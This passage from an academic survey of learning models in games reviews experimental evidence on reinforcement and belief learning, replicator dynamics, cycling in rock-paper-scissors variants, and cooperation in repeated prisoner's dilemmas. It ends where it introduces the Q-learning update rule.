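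*Results of Games 1st choice prediction competition* (2010) concluded that small-sample models have a large advantage over models that use running averages, including traditional reinforcement learning and fictitious play. The evidence for these games is strong because the predictions came before the data and covered many games. But part of the advantage doesn't come from memory. When the competition's organisers made the fictitious play model less sensitive to payoff differences in games with more variable payoffs, its score fell from 7.6 to 3.7, which closed more than half the gap to their best model. The gambles also made payoffs unusually noisy, and small samples would miss fewer rare events in an experiment with steady payoffs.

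### Recovering a model that is already known

No one knows which learning rule human subjects really use, so researchers cannot tell from a contest on human data whether their method picks the right one. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, solved this by simulating the subjects. Salmon chose a rule, had computer players use it to generate an experiment's worth of choices, and then applied the standard statistical methods as if people had made the choices. If a method often picks the wrong rule in this test, its results on real subjects deserve little trust. Salmon tested four methods, and all of them had difficulty telling the rules apart. Fudenberg and Levine cite this result as one reason they say little about the contests in their review.

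A game with a mixed equilibrium shows why δ is hard to estimate. *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data* (Ichimura and Bracht, 2001) analyses matching pennies, in which a player earns 4 if she wins and nothing if she loses. After a win, EWA adds 4 to the attraction of the action she played. After a loss, it adds 4δ to the attraction of the other action, which would have won. Under the logit choice rule, her response to wins therefore identifies 4β, and her response to losses identifies 4βδ. The estimate of δ is the ratio of the second to the first.

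If both responses are small, the ratio is very uncertain. Suppose the two attractions start equal and β is 0.1. After a loss, the player repeats her action 45 per cent of the time if δ is 0.5 and 40 per cent if δ is 1. About 400 choices after a loss would separate the two values with reasonable confidence. If β is 0.01, the figures are 49.5 and 49 per cent, and telling them apart would take about 40,000 such choices. If people play the equilibrium mixture, β is zero and δ has no effect. Ichimura and Bracht think this may be nearly true of the matching pennies experiment they based their simulations on.

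They were more optimistic than Salmon about careful estimation. In their simulations, the maximum likelihood method, which chooses the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable, performed well with samples of the usual size if there were enough players. When players forget, adding rounds does little to make up for having few players, because the influence of initial attractions fades and later choices carry little information about them. However, the simulated players all had the same parameters, while real players differ.

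### When players differ

Most comparisons of learning models fit one set of parameters to all subjects. Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, showed that if players' parameters differ, this pooling can strongly favour reinforcement over belief learning. The bias affects both how well each model appears to fit and the estimated weight on each kind of learning in a combined model such as EWA.

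An example shows where the bias comes from. Suppose everyone is a belief learner with δ equal to 1, and everyone expects U to pay 1 more than D in every round. Half the players have a sensitivity β of about 0.4 and choose U 60 per cent of the time. The other half have a β of about 2.2 and choose it 90 per cent of the time. The best prediction a belief model with a single β can make is 75 per cent for everyone.

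A player's own past choices would improve this prediction, because they show which group she probably belongs to. Those who chose U in the last round choose it again 78 per cent of the time, while those who chose D choose U next only 66 per cent of the time. After ten rounds, the difference is larger:

| Times the player chose U in ten rounds | Chance that she has the higher β | Chance that she chooses U next |
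|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4% | 61% |
| 10 | 98% | 89% |

Reinforcement models use this information, although they were not designed to. A player who has chosen U ten times has received ten payoffs from it, so her score for U is high and the model predicts that she will keep choosing it. The scores in a belief model depend only on what opponents did, which is the same for both players. The pooled analysis therefore favours reinforcement, and in EWA it pushes the estimate of δ below 1, although no one in the example learns by reinforcement. Testing the models on held-out final rounds would not reveal the mistake, because past choices still distinguish the players well.

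The remedy is to let parameters vary between players. Wilcox found that this can greatly reduce the bias even when the assumed pattern of variation is wrong. Researchers can also estimate each person's parameters separately, but 60 rounds of play from one person provide little data for a model with six or seven parameters.

A tendency to repeat the last action can have the same effect even if everyone is alike. Suppose that in matching pennies, people shift 10 percentage points towards whichever action would have won the last round, and another 10 towards the action they just took. They repeat their action 70 per cent of the time after a win (50 + 10 + 10) and 50 per cent after a loss (50 − 10 + 10). An analyst who leaves the tendency to repeat out of the model sees a response to wins and none to losses, and estimates δ as zero, even though these people weigh realised and foregone payoffs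 equally. This is a realistic worry, because people in the market entry games repeated their last choice about three quarters of the time.

### The next choice or the whole path

Habits are the biggest problem in one-step prediction, where the model receives a subject's actual choices up to round t and predicts round t + 1. Camerer and Ho estimated their model this way. Erev and Roth used whole-path simulation, where the model receives only the game and the parameters, and simulated players generate all the choices. The model therefore can't use a real person's past choices as a proxy for her habits.

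In the example with two groups of belief learners, one-step prediction favours a low δ because the model's predictions can then adjust to which players tend to choose U. A whole-path simulation only has to reproduce the average, a steady 75 per cent. A belief model with δ equal to 1 and a single β of 1.1 reproduces it exactly, so a low δ has no advantage.

Published estimates show a similar pattern. Yechiam and Rakow note in *The effect of foregone payoffs on choices from experience* that studies using one-step prediction have found that people give less weight to foregone payoffs than to realised ones, while studies using simulation have found about equal weight. They cite Erev and Haruvy's argument that one-step estimates fit the particular task too closely and so predict poorly in others.

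To test this, Yechiam and Rakow used data from 40 volunteers who each did four tasks of 100 rounds. In each round, a volunteer chose between two options that won or lost points, then saw the results of both. One option gradually became better or worse, so attention to the unchosen option was useful. They compared a model that gives foregone payoffs full weight with one that estimates a weight between 0 and 1 for each person and task. A third model allowed weights of up to 5.

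The two models with an estimated weight did clearly better at one-step prediction within a task, scoring 46.3 and 47.8 compared with 32.4 for the equal-weight model, even after a penalty of about 4.6 points for the extra parameter. In the third model, the estimated weight was below 1 in 74 per cent of cases. Yechiam and Rakow then used each person's parameters from one task to predict that person's choices in the other three. Here the equal-weight model predicted best, 9.3 points better than random guessing. The model with weights between 0 and 1 was only 1.0 point better than guessing, and the most flexible model was 10.6 points worse.

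The estimated weight was also not stable for a given person across the four tasks. On a consistency measure that is close to 1 for a stable trait, it scored −0.11 in one model and 0.13 in the other, while the learning rate in the equal-weight model scored 0.76. This is good evidence that one-step fit exaggerated the discounting. It is weaker evidence that the true weight is exactly 1, because the transfer test found no statistically significant difference between equal weights and weights between 0 and 1 (p = 0.18). People also made these decisions alone, without an opponent whose behaviour might change.

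The method of prediction does not explain every low estimate either. When the organisers of the market entry competition fitted EWA to whole paths, the best δ was again 0.5. Their score included how often people switched, and a low δ may have helped the model reproduce people's tendency to repeat their choices. Simulation prevents the model from using a subject's past choices, but it cannot separate reinforcement from this tendency if the model can produce repetition only through reinforcement.

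Forgetting raises a related problem for Roth-Erev learning. *Evaluating generalizability and parameter consistency in learning models* (Yechiam and Busemeyer, 2008) compared two rules that reinforce only the chosen action. One moves that action's score towards the latest payoff and leaves the others unchanged. The other, based on Erev and Roth's version with forgetting, shrinks every action's score each round as well as reinforcing the chosen one. The rule with forgetting fitted individual choices better but was worse at predicting the same person's choices in a new task. This is probably because the scores of unplayed actions fade, so the remaining scores mostly reflect the person's recent choices.

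These results show that a fair comparison must do more than adjust for the number of parameters. Both rules in Yechiam and Busemeyer's study had three parameters, so counting them could not have revealed the problem, and in the study of foregone payoffs the usual penalty for an extra parameter was too small. Predicting behaviour in new games is a better test. EWA's defenders can cite *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games*, in which Ho, Camerer and Chong found that the self-tuning version does this as well as the full model, with fewer parameters.

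### Looking for two signals in the brain

Brain activity might provide independent evidence if choices alone cannot separate the two kinds of learning. In *Dissociable neural representations of reinforcement and belief prediction errors underlie strategic learning*, Zhu, Mathewson and Hsu (2012) compared brain activity during a strategic game with the prediction errors that the learning models imply. A prediction error is the gap between the predicted outcome and the actual one. A reinforcement learner's error depends on the payoff she received, while a belief learner's error also depends on what the opponent's choice reveals about the value of her own actions.

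Both the reinforcement error and the belief error correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to reward. The belief error also correlated with activity in the rostral anterior cingulate, towards the front of the brain. Activity there varied with how much each person engaged in belief learning.

The link with differences between people is the most useful finding, because a formula that merely fits choices well would not predict where in the brain those differences appear. This link supports the idea that people combine two processes, which the estimates of δ could not establish. However, the researchers calculated both errors from a learning model fitted to behaviour, so if the model fails to separate habit from reinforcement, the errors will too. The shared activity in the ventral striatum also shows that the two signals are only partly separate.

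### Designs that separate the models

Choosing a different game can separate the models better than running more rounds of matching pennies. A beauty contest can rule out pure reinforcement within a few rounds, because the losers learn even though they earn nothing. Announcing new payoffs halfway through a game can show whether players rely on beliefs or on stored scores for actions.

The experimenter can also hide foregone payoffs from some groups, which should make no difference to people who learn only from realised payoffs. A habit that is equally common in the groups that see foregone payoffs and the groups that don't cannot produce a difference between them. Other useful steps are having many people play, asking some of them for their beliefs, and giving each person several different tasks. Before recruiting anyone, the experimenter can run Salmon's test on the planned design, simulating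 players who follow each rule and checking whether the analysis identifies the rule they used.

Duffy and Hopkins varied the information players received in their market entry game, and the results contradicted both reinforcement learning and fictitious play models. Subjects who saw what each of the other players had done, as well as their own payoffs, learned to play a pure equilibrium relatively quickly, while groups that saw only their own payoffs were slow. Payoffs depend only on how many people enter, so neither kind of model predicts that knowing who entered would help.

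## Do groups of players move as the dynamics predict?

The replicator equation describes how the share of a population using each strategy changes, so researchers can also test it on the choices of a group. Averaging over the group removes some of the habits and luck that make individual choices hard to interpret. The test is whether the equation correctly predicts which way the group moves and whether it settles down.

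### Replicator dynamics against belief learning

*A comparison of learning and replicator dynamics using experimental data* (Cheung and Friedman, 1998) compares the replicator dynamics with a simple model of belief learning. The data came from 18 laboratory sessions with 8 to 16 paid players each, and included more than 100 runs of ten or more rounds. In every game, each player had two actions and the only equilibrium was mixed. Some games had a single population of players, and others had two, one in Row's role and one in Column's.

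Cheung and Friedman knew that the belief model's parameters differed significantly between players and between treatments. They ignored these differences so that both models would have the same number of free parameters. The belief model did better even though this put it at a disadvantage.

The result is evidence against the replicator dynamics in particular. In a one-population game with two actions, a group following the replicator equation moves back as soon as it overshoots the equilibrium, because only current payoffs matter. Belief learners also take earlier rounds into account, so they may keep moving away from the equilibrium until their beliefs reflect the change in play.

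### Equilibria that learners should leave

Nash equilibrium makes the same kind of prediction whether or not an equilibrium is stable under learning, but learning models predict that players will approach a stable mixed equilibrium and move away from an unstable one. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins (2006) tested for this difference in *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*. They were testing a possibility that Lloyd Shapley discovered in 1964, that in some games with three actions per player, fictitious play cycles forever and even the overall frequencies of the actions never settle.

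The 128 subjects, students in Montreal, each played one of two games 100 times with a fixed partner and saw only their own payoffs. In the unstable game, the best response to L was C, the best response to C was R, and the best response to R was L. In the stable game, one player had these payoffs, but the other did best by matching the first player's choice. This made it a rescaled zero-sum game, in which stochastic fictitious play converges.

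Stochastic fictitious play predicts instability only if players respond strongly enough to payoffs. Some pairs therefore played for payoffs 16/9 times as large, which lowered the critical value of β from about 0.0125 to 0.007. Estimates of β from an earlier experiment, converted to the same scale, ranged from 0.01 to 0.021, so instability could be expected only with the higher payoffs.

Average play was close to equilibrium in all four treatments. In the unstable game with low payoffs, the equilibrium frequencies of the three actions are 28, 33 and 39 per cent, and subjects chose them 29, 36 and 35 per cent of the time. The averages settled after about 25 rounds, whereas classical fictitious play predicts ever-longer swings.

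But in every treatment, players tended to choose the best response to their opponent's previous action, so they were not randomising independently. In the unstable game with high payoffs, the two players' choices looked independent in the first 50 rounds but not in the last 50. In the stable games, the correlation weakened over time. Learning theory predicts changes in these directions, but over all 100 rounds the cycles were about as strong in the stable games as in the unstable ones.

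This evidence weakly supports a wide class of learning rules. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins point out that reinforcement learning makes similar predictions for these games. Players' quick responses to their opponent's last action fit stochastic fictitious play with a short memory better than a rule whose step size keeps shrinking.

### The average of an endless cycle

In that experiment, the average of the predicted cycle was too close to the equilibrium to tell the two apart. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2010), in *Testing the TASP*, separated them by adding a fourth action, Dumb, to rock-paper-scissors. The table gives the row player's payoffs in their unstable game.

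| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Dumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 90 | 0 | 120 | 20 |
| **Paper** | 120 | 90 | 0 | 20 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 120 | 90 | 20 |
| **Dumb** | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The unstable and stable versions of the game have the same single equilibrium, in which players choose Dumb half the time and each other action a sixth of the time, and every action pays 45 on average. In the unstable version, two people who both choose Rock earn 90 each, while a winner and a loser average only 60, so an action gains from becoming more common. In the stable version, a tie pays 60 and a win 150, so a winner and a loser average 75 and a common action is at a disadvantage.

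Suppose everyone in the unstable game uses fictitious play and has the same beliefs. Their beliefs end up cycling around a triangle, which economists call a Shapley polygon. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in an earlier version of *Testing the TASP*, give its corners. At one corner, players expect Rock with probability 0.69, Paper with 0.08 and Scissors with 0.23. Paper is then the best response, so everyone plays it until the belief in Paper has risen to 0.69 and the beliefs in Rock and Scissors have fallen to a third of their earlier values. Scissors then becomes the best response, and later Rock.

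In classical fictitious play, the number of rounds has to triple before the belief in Rock can fall to a third. If one side of the triangle ends in round 100, the next ends in round 300 and the one after that in round 900. The latest action always dominates the record, so the overall frequencies never converge. In weighted fictitious play, old observations lose weight at a constant rate. With φ = 0.9, every side takes about ten rounds, and the frequencies converge to the average over a full circuit, called the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP).

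After each round, the belief in an action moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 if players chose it and towards 0 if they did not. Over a full circuit these movements cancel, so the average belief in an action equals the share of rounds in which players chose it. Players choose an action only when it is the best response, so the TASP gives Rock, Paper and Scissors a third each and Dumb nothing.

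The TASP differs from the equilibrium because players can keep best responding even when the actions don't earn the same on average. Against an even mixture of Rock, Paper and Scissors, Dumb would earn 90 and the others 70. But players respond to their current beliefs, and under those beliefs they always expect at least one of the other three to earn as much as Dumb or more. The replicator loops in Row and Column's game, by contrast, average to the equilibrium.

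On the triangle, the best of the other three actions pays 90, the same as Dumb. Players who respond imprecisely to payoffs will therefore choose Dumb fairly often even if they are cycling. Under stochastic fictitious play, the frequency of Dumb approaches zero only when β is very large. If β is below about 0.17, players don't cycle and instead settle at a quantal response equilibrium that is the same in both games.

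### How often players chose Dumb

In each of the 12 main sessions, the computer randomly rematched 12 subjects for 80 rounds. Half the sessions used the unstable game and half the stable one. Cason and colleagues also varied the stakes, paying $5 per 100 points in some sessions and $2 in others. The table shows how often subjects chose Dumb.

| | All 80 rounds | Last 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable game, high payoffs | 26% | 36% |
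| Unstable game, low payoffs | 37% | 44% |
| Stable game, high payoffs | 38% | 43% |
| Stable game, low payoffs | 42% | 43% |

Subjects chose the strategy Dumb least often in the unstable game with high payoffs, as the theory predicts. Cason and colleagues used the trend in each treatment to estimate how often subjects would choose Dumb in the long run. The estimates for the two games differed significantly with high payoffs (p = 0.028, one-tailed) but not with low payoffs (p = 0.12). Neither Nash equilibrium nor quantal response equilibrium can explain a difference between the games.

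But Dumb was becoming more common in every treatment. The long-run estimate for the unstable game with high payoffs was 26 per cent, although subjects were already choosing Dumb 36 per cent of the time in the last five rounds. Six more sessions of 160 rounds, all with high payoffs, give better evidence. In the second half of these sessions, the frequency of Dumb stayed between 33 and 40 per cent in the unstable game and was higher in the stable one. The estimated long-run frequencies for the two games again differed significantly, and the estimate for the stable game did not differ significantly from one half.

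The subjects' beliefs also fit the theory. The subjects reported their expectations before each round of the main sessions. In three treatments, these expectations changed about 24 per cent less from round to round in the second half than in the first. In the unstable game with high payoffs, expectations changed only 2 per cent less.

The fitted learning models do not explain the result, however. Cason and colleagues estimated β at 0.010 to 0.015, far too low for stochastic fictitious play to predict cycles. Letting parameters vary between players raised the average to only 0.02 to 0.07. The estimated weight on foregone payoffs, δ, was close to zero, which suggests reinforcement learning. But when they simulated reinforcement models, including those of Erev and Roth, the frequency of Dumb rose to about 30 to 35 per cent in both games, with no difference between the games.

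The experiment therefore shows that stability under learning matters, but not which learning rule people used. The unstable game's equilibrium is also unstable under the replicator dynamics, so the difference between the games does not specifically support that equation.

### Cycles in rock-paper-scissors

The experiment with Dumb found no clear cycles in players' choices. Neither did a similarly designed study by Hoffman, Suetens, Nowak and Gneezy, although players stayed further from equilibrium in its most unstable game. In both experiments everyone chose at the same moment, whereas the differential equations describe gradual movement.

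In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) let groups of eight players adjust their choices continuously for three minutes at a time. Each player earned money according to how well her mixture of actions performed against the group's average mixture. A coloured map on her screen showed the current payoff to every possible mixture. In the "instant" treatment, her mixture changed as soon as she clicked on a new one. In the "slow" treatment, moving from one pure action to another took ten seconds.

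To detect cycles, the researchers drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle of possible mixtures and counted how often the group crossed it in each direction. Their cycle rotation index subtracts the number of clockwise crossings from the number of anticlockwise crossings, then divides the result by the total number of crossings. It is 1 if the group always crosses anticlockwise, −1 if always clockwise, and close to 0 if the group has no consistent direction. In the stable game with instant adjustment, groups crossed the line an average of 24.1 times anticlockwise and 5.8 times clockwise per three-minute period.

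Groups cycled significantly in every continuous treatment. They moved anticlockwise in the stable game and one unstable game, and clockwise in the other unstable game, where the order of best responses is reversed. Learning theory predicts this reversal, and a display that drew people round the screen in one direction could not have produced it.

The average choices also moved towards the TASP in the unstable games. The table gives the percentage of each action and the average payoff.

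| | A | B | C | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, all games | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| Stable game, slow | 23.6 | 26.5 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| TASP, unstable game | 24.2 | 31.0 | 44.9 | 51.1 |
| Unstable game, slow | 22.8 | 28.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Unstable game, instant | 24.7 | 31.8 | 43.5 | 49.8 |
| TASP, reversed unstable game | 31.0 | 24.2 | 44.9 | 51.1 |
| Reversed unstable game, slow | 30.3 | 24.0 | 45.7 | 48.8 |

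The replicator dynamics and other learning rules predict cycles of different sizes. In the unstable games, cycles under the replicator equation grow until the group reaches the edge of the triangle. Under best response dynamics, the group approaches the Shapley triangle, where its average squared distance from equilibrium is 0.187. The observed cycles were significantly smaller than this in every treatment. In the first unstable game, they shrank between the first and last of five successive periods in 10 of 12 cases.

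Cason and colleagues conclude that imprecise best responses explain the data better. The result is evidence against the replicator equation without a perturbation, but not against every form of reinforcement learning, because experimentation also keeps players away from the edge. The coloured map may also have made people more likely to best-respond, since it showed them their foregone payoffs at a glance.

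The groups also kept cycling in the stable game, where both theories predict convergence. Their cycles were smaller than in the unstable games, but even in later periods the groups were typically about 0.1 from the equilibrium. Cason and colleagues suggest that adjustment in large steps can keep cycles going. Chance is another possible reason, since one person in a group of eight can noticeably shift the average and start the group cycling again.

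Chance can also hide cycles. If eight people independently chose single actions with the equilibrium probabilities, the group would typically be about 0.28 from the equilibrium by chance. When Cason and colleagues made everyone choose simultaneously every nine seconds, they found no significant cycles in the stable game. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) disputes this finding. It corrects two mathematical mistakes in the counting method, moves the line through the whole triangle, and reports significant cycles in all the treatments with simultaneous choices.

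Counting crossings shows which way a group circles, but not how its speed varies. Wang, Chen and Wang (2016), in *Testability of evolutionary game dynamics based on experimental economics data*, propose comparing the models' predictions with the observed speed and angular momentum, which depends on the group's speed and its distance from the centre. These comparisons could distinguish the two theories more directly. Near a corner of the triangle, the replicator equation predicts very slow movement because the other actions are rare, whereas best responders leave quickly once a different action pays more.

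### Sorting in the market entry game

In the market entry game of Duffy and Hopkins, learning theory predicts that the six players will sort into two who always enter and four who always stay out. Each group played 100 rounds, twice as many as in the market entry prediction competition.

Duffy and Hopkins ran three sessions in each of three treatments. With limited information, players saw only their own payoffs. With aggregate information, they also knew the payoff rule and saw how many people had entered. With full information, they also saw who had entered. Duffy and Hopkins used a Gini coefficient to measure how unequally the players divided the entries. It is 0 if everyone enters equally often and 0.67 if two players share all the entries equally.

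| | Average Gini coefficient, last 10 rounds | Sessions that ended fully sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Limited information | 0.62 | 0 of 3 |
| Aggregate information | 0.50 | 0 of 3 |
| Full information | 0.65 | 2 of 3 |

With full information, one group stayed sorted for the last 46 rounds and another for the last 15. The third stayed sorted for only seven rounds before the pattern broke down. With limited information, by the end three or four players in each group stayed out at least 90 per cent of the time, but the rest had not settled.

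The movement towards sorting supports a wide class of learning rules, since Roth-Erev learning and stochastic fictitious play both predict it. It is harder to explain why players with aggregate information, who had everything they needed for fictitious play, sorted no faster than players who saw only their own payoffs.

Players did use the extra information. Duffy and Hopkins tested whether a player was more likely to enter when entry had paid well in the past, separating the rounds in which she entered from those in which she stayed out. With limited information, her actual earnings from entering mattered most. With aggregate or full information, the amount she would have earned by entering in the rounds she stayed out had a significant effect, but her actual earnings from entering did not. Players seem to have switched from simple reinforcement to hypothetical reinforcement when they had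 the information to do so, which neither model predicts.

Seeing who entered may have helped because players could learn which of the others were determined to enter. In the group that sorted first, three players competed for the two places, and their average payoff fell to $6.20 a round over ten rounds, when staying out would have paid $8. One eventually gave up. Duffy and Hopkins found no other clear case of a player accepting losses to establish herself as an entrant, and it did not pay off. Compared with staying out, each of the three lost $18 over those ten rounds, while the two who remained gained only $9.20 each over the last 46.

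## What happens when players keep meeting the same opponent?

When two people keep meeting, what one does now can change what the other does later. Each may reward the other for cooperating or punish them for cheating. Learning rules that score single actions leave out these later effects, because they score an action only by what it earned in the round it was taken.

### Scoring actions or scoring strategies

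Suppose the same two people play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, she earns 5 and the other earns nothing. When her opponent cooperates with probability q, a player earns 3q on average by cooperating and 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, by defecting. She therefore earns 1 + q more by defecting, whatever q is. If a Roth-Erev learner has a propensity of 5 for each action and her opponent cooperates half the time, her probability of cooperating falls on average from 0.5 to 0.476 after one round. As both players learn, they drift towards mutual defection.

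Hypothetical reinforcement makes the decline in cooperation steadier. Each time the opponent cooperates, the player credits defection with 5 and cooperation with 3. She calculates the 5 by holding the opponent's action fixed, which is correct for that round but ignores what he would have done next.

Now suppose she applies the same rule to strategies that cover all ten rounds. One is to always defect. Another is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous action. The table gives her total earnings.

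| | Opponent plays tit-for-tat | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 |

Always defecting against tit-for-tat earns 5 once and then 1 in each of the other nine rounds, so the score now includes the opponent's retaliation. If the opponent is equally likely to use either strategy, tit-for-tat earns 19.5 on average and always defecting earns 12. If a player starts with a propensity of 50 for each strategy, her probability of choosing tit-for-tat rises on average to 0.512 after one set of ten rounds. Under the replicator equation, the probability of tit-for-tat rises whenever the opponent uses it with a probability above 1/17. The same reinforcement rule now leads towards cooperation from most starting points.

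The result depends on which strategies the modeller includes. A player who follows tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 32 against tit-for-tat, so reinforcement would favour her strategy over plain tit-for-tat. Once many players defect in the tenth round, it pays to defect in the ninth, and cooperation can break down round by round, starting from the last. Experimenters usually avoid this by letting chance decide when the game stops.

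Players also have too many strategies to learn about one at a time. A strategy that looks back only one round specifies one of two actions for the first round and for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, which gives 32 strategies. Someone who plays the repeated game twenty times cannot try them all. She also cannot easily reinforce the strategies she did not try, because she may not know what they would have earned. If she always defected, for example, she never found out whether her opponent would have reciprocated cooperation.

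### Teaching an opponent

A player who realises that her opponent is learning can try to influence what he learns. Suppose two players each choose Safe or Bold. Safe always pays 1, while Bold pays 3 if both choose it and nothing otherwise. The opponent uses fictitious play, starting with counts of 5 for Safe and 0 for Bold. He will choose Bold once he thinks the probability that she will choose it is above 1/3.

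If she chooses Bold from the start, his belief rises to 1/6, then 2/7, then 3/8, and he switches in the fourth round. She gives up 1 in each of the first three rounds and gains 2 in every later one, so she comes out ahead if the game lasts at least five rounds. If she met a new opponent from a large group each round, she would bear the whole loss and strangers would get most of the benefit.

Camerer, Ho and Chong built this kind of foresight into their EWA model in 2002. In their sophisticated EWA, a share m of the players are sophisticated and the rest learn by ordinary EWA. The sophisticated players believe that their own share is m′, which may be wrong. They forecast the opponent's next choice as

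m′ × (what a sophisticated player would do) + (1 − m′) × (what an EWA learner would do)

and then tend to choose actions that do well against this forecast. If m is zero, the model is ordinary EWA. If m and m′ are both 1, everyone responds to a correct forecast of everyone else, and the result is a quantal response equilibrium.

Teaching requires planning more than one round ahead. In the example, a sophisticated player who cared only about the next round would correctly forecast that her opponent would choose Safe, and would choose Safe herself. A far-sighted player compares plans for all the remaining rounds, including how each plan would change the opponent's attractions, and chooses Bold. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that the extended model predicted better than ordinary EWA in beauty contests and in a repeated trust game, where a borrower can repay early loans to teach lenders to keep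 lending.

Sophisticated players can also use information that simpler learning rules ignore. They need to know an opponent's payoffs to forecast how the opponent will learn. This could explain why subjects in the best-shot game learned faster when they knew both players' payoff tables. Teaching is not always profitable, and it wasn't for the three people who competed for two places in Duffy and Hopkins's market.

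### Learning how to begin

A simpler model assumes that people learn only how to start with a new partner. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested it in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* on data from 17 papers, covering 161 laboratory sessions, 2,612 participants and 232,298 choices. Each participant played a series of supergames, each a complete repeated game with one partner. After every round, the supergame continued with a fixed probability c. When it ended, everyone got a new partner.

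The data suggested that learning mainly affected the first round of each supergame. Cooperation in that round rose over the session in games that favoured cooperation and fell in games that did not. In later rounds, people cooperated 97 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 5 per cent after mutual defection, and about a third of the time after a round in which only one player had cooperated. These figures were much the same early and late in a session and in games with different payoffs.

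Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder scale payoffs so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. A lone defector earns 1 + g and a lone cooperator loses l. To measure how favourable a game is, they imagine a population in which half the people always defect and half use grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and defecting ever after. Grim trigger earns an expected 1/(1 − c) against itself and −l against a defector. Always defecting earns 1 + g against grim trigger and nothing against another defector. The two strategies do equally well if

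1/(1 − c) − l = 1 + g, or c = (g + l)/(1 + g + l)

The index Δ is the game's actual continuation probability minus this critical value. With g = l = 2, the critical value is 0.8.

A participant then cooperates in the first round of a supergame with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bΔ + e)))

where e stands for her experience and starts at zero. If she began the last supergame by cooperating and earned V in total, she adds λV to e. If she began by defecting, she subtracts λV. After the first round she cooperates with fixed probabilities that depend only on what happened in the previous round. The model has six parameters: a, b, λ and three of these fixed probabilities.

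The estimates were −0.268 for a, 1.291 for b and 0.182 for λ. If c is 0.8 and g and l are both 2, Δ is zero and a newcomer cooperates with probability 0.43. Five rounds of mutual cooperation raise this to 0.66. If instead she defects against a cooperator in the first round and both defect in the next four, she earns 3 by defecting and her probability of cooperating falls to 0.31. If the roles in the first round are reversed, she loses 2 by cooperating and the probability falls to about 0.35.

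The experience term equals λ times the difference between everything the player has earned in supergames she began by cooperating and everything she has earned in those she began by defecting. This is the earlier cumulative reinforcement rule, with logit choice and no weight on foregone payoffs, applied to two ways of starting a supergame instead of two actions. Retaliation affects what she learns because V covers the whole supergame. The model uses fixed probabilities to represent reciprocity as a habit that people bring to the laboratory, not something they learn there.

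### Against richer models and machine learning

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated whole sessions without using any choices from the session they were predicting. The simulated participants played supergames of the same lengths as the real participants did. The table gives the typical error in predicting a session's average rate of cooperation, in percentage points. The second column shows the error when predicting one group of games, such as those with a high Δ, from data on the other games. The third shows the error when predicting the second halves of sessions from the first halves of other sessions.

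| | Other sessions | Different kinds of game | Second halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every session | 22.7 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| Regression on Δ alone | 13.7 | 16.0 | 16.8 |
| Best machine-learning method | 12.0 | 15.3 | 15.9 |
| First-round learning | 11.7 | 13.3 | 14.8 |

The learning model's small lead over machine learning in the first column is not statistically significant, but its lead in the last column is. In the middle column, the learning model did significantly better than all the other methods except the best of them, and that difference narrowly missed significance. Machine learning was at some disadvantage because 161 sessions are few for such methods. But the learning model's advantage grew when the task moved further from the data used to fit it, as one would hope if the model captures something about behaviour.

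More complicated versions hardly helped. The typical error was 11.8 points when people could learn after every kind of outcome. Allowing two types of people with different parameters reduced the error by too little to change the rounded figure of 11.7. Models in which people reinforce whole strategies, as in the example with tit-for-tat, did significantly worse. One in which people reinforced always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat had a typical error of 13.2 points, even after Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder let players make occasional mistakes. A model in which players have beliefs about how many others play tit-for-tat had an error of 13.8.

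Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder suggest that people learn only about the first round because learning takes effort and most of the gain comes from getting the start right. They calculated what one person could earn in a session if everyone else behaved as the model predicts. With the best fixed strategy that depends only on the previous round, she would earn 43.6. Learning how to begin would raise this to 54.3, and learning in every situation would add only another 1.1.

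Because each person learns from her own partners, identical people can come to behave very differently. Someone whose first few partners defect may stop cooperating, even in a game that favours cooperation. Whole sessions can diverge in the same way. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated 14 people playing 10,000 supergames with c = 0.5 and Δ = 0.11. The median rate of cooperation was 40 per cent, but the rate ranged from 0 to 79 per cent across the middle 90 per cent of simulations. An experimenter who ran only two sessions could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the game.

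The same result makes it harder to tell how much people differ. Wilcox showed that ignoring real differences between people can make belief learners look like reinforcement learners, but here luck can make identical learners look like different types. The model also predicts averages, so its accuracy is not strong evidence that each participant adds up payoffs in this way. It applies to games in which players see exactly what their partner did, but when mistakes can hide a partner's intentions, people seem to look back further than one round.

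### How Q-learning differs from Roth-Erev learning

Q-learning, an algorithm from computer science, can learn reciprocity from nothing but its own payoffs. It keeps a separate score for each action in each situation, or state. In a prisoner's dilemma the state can be what both players did in the previous round. If the algorithm takes action k in state s, earns π and arrives in state s′, the new score is

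(1 − α)Q(s, k) + α[π + c × max Q(s′, j)]

where α is the step size, c is the continuation probability and max Q(s′, j) is the highest score of any action j in the new state.

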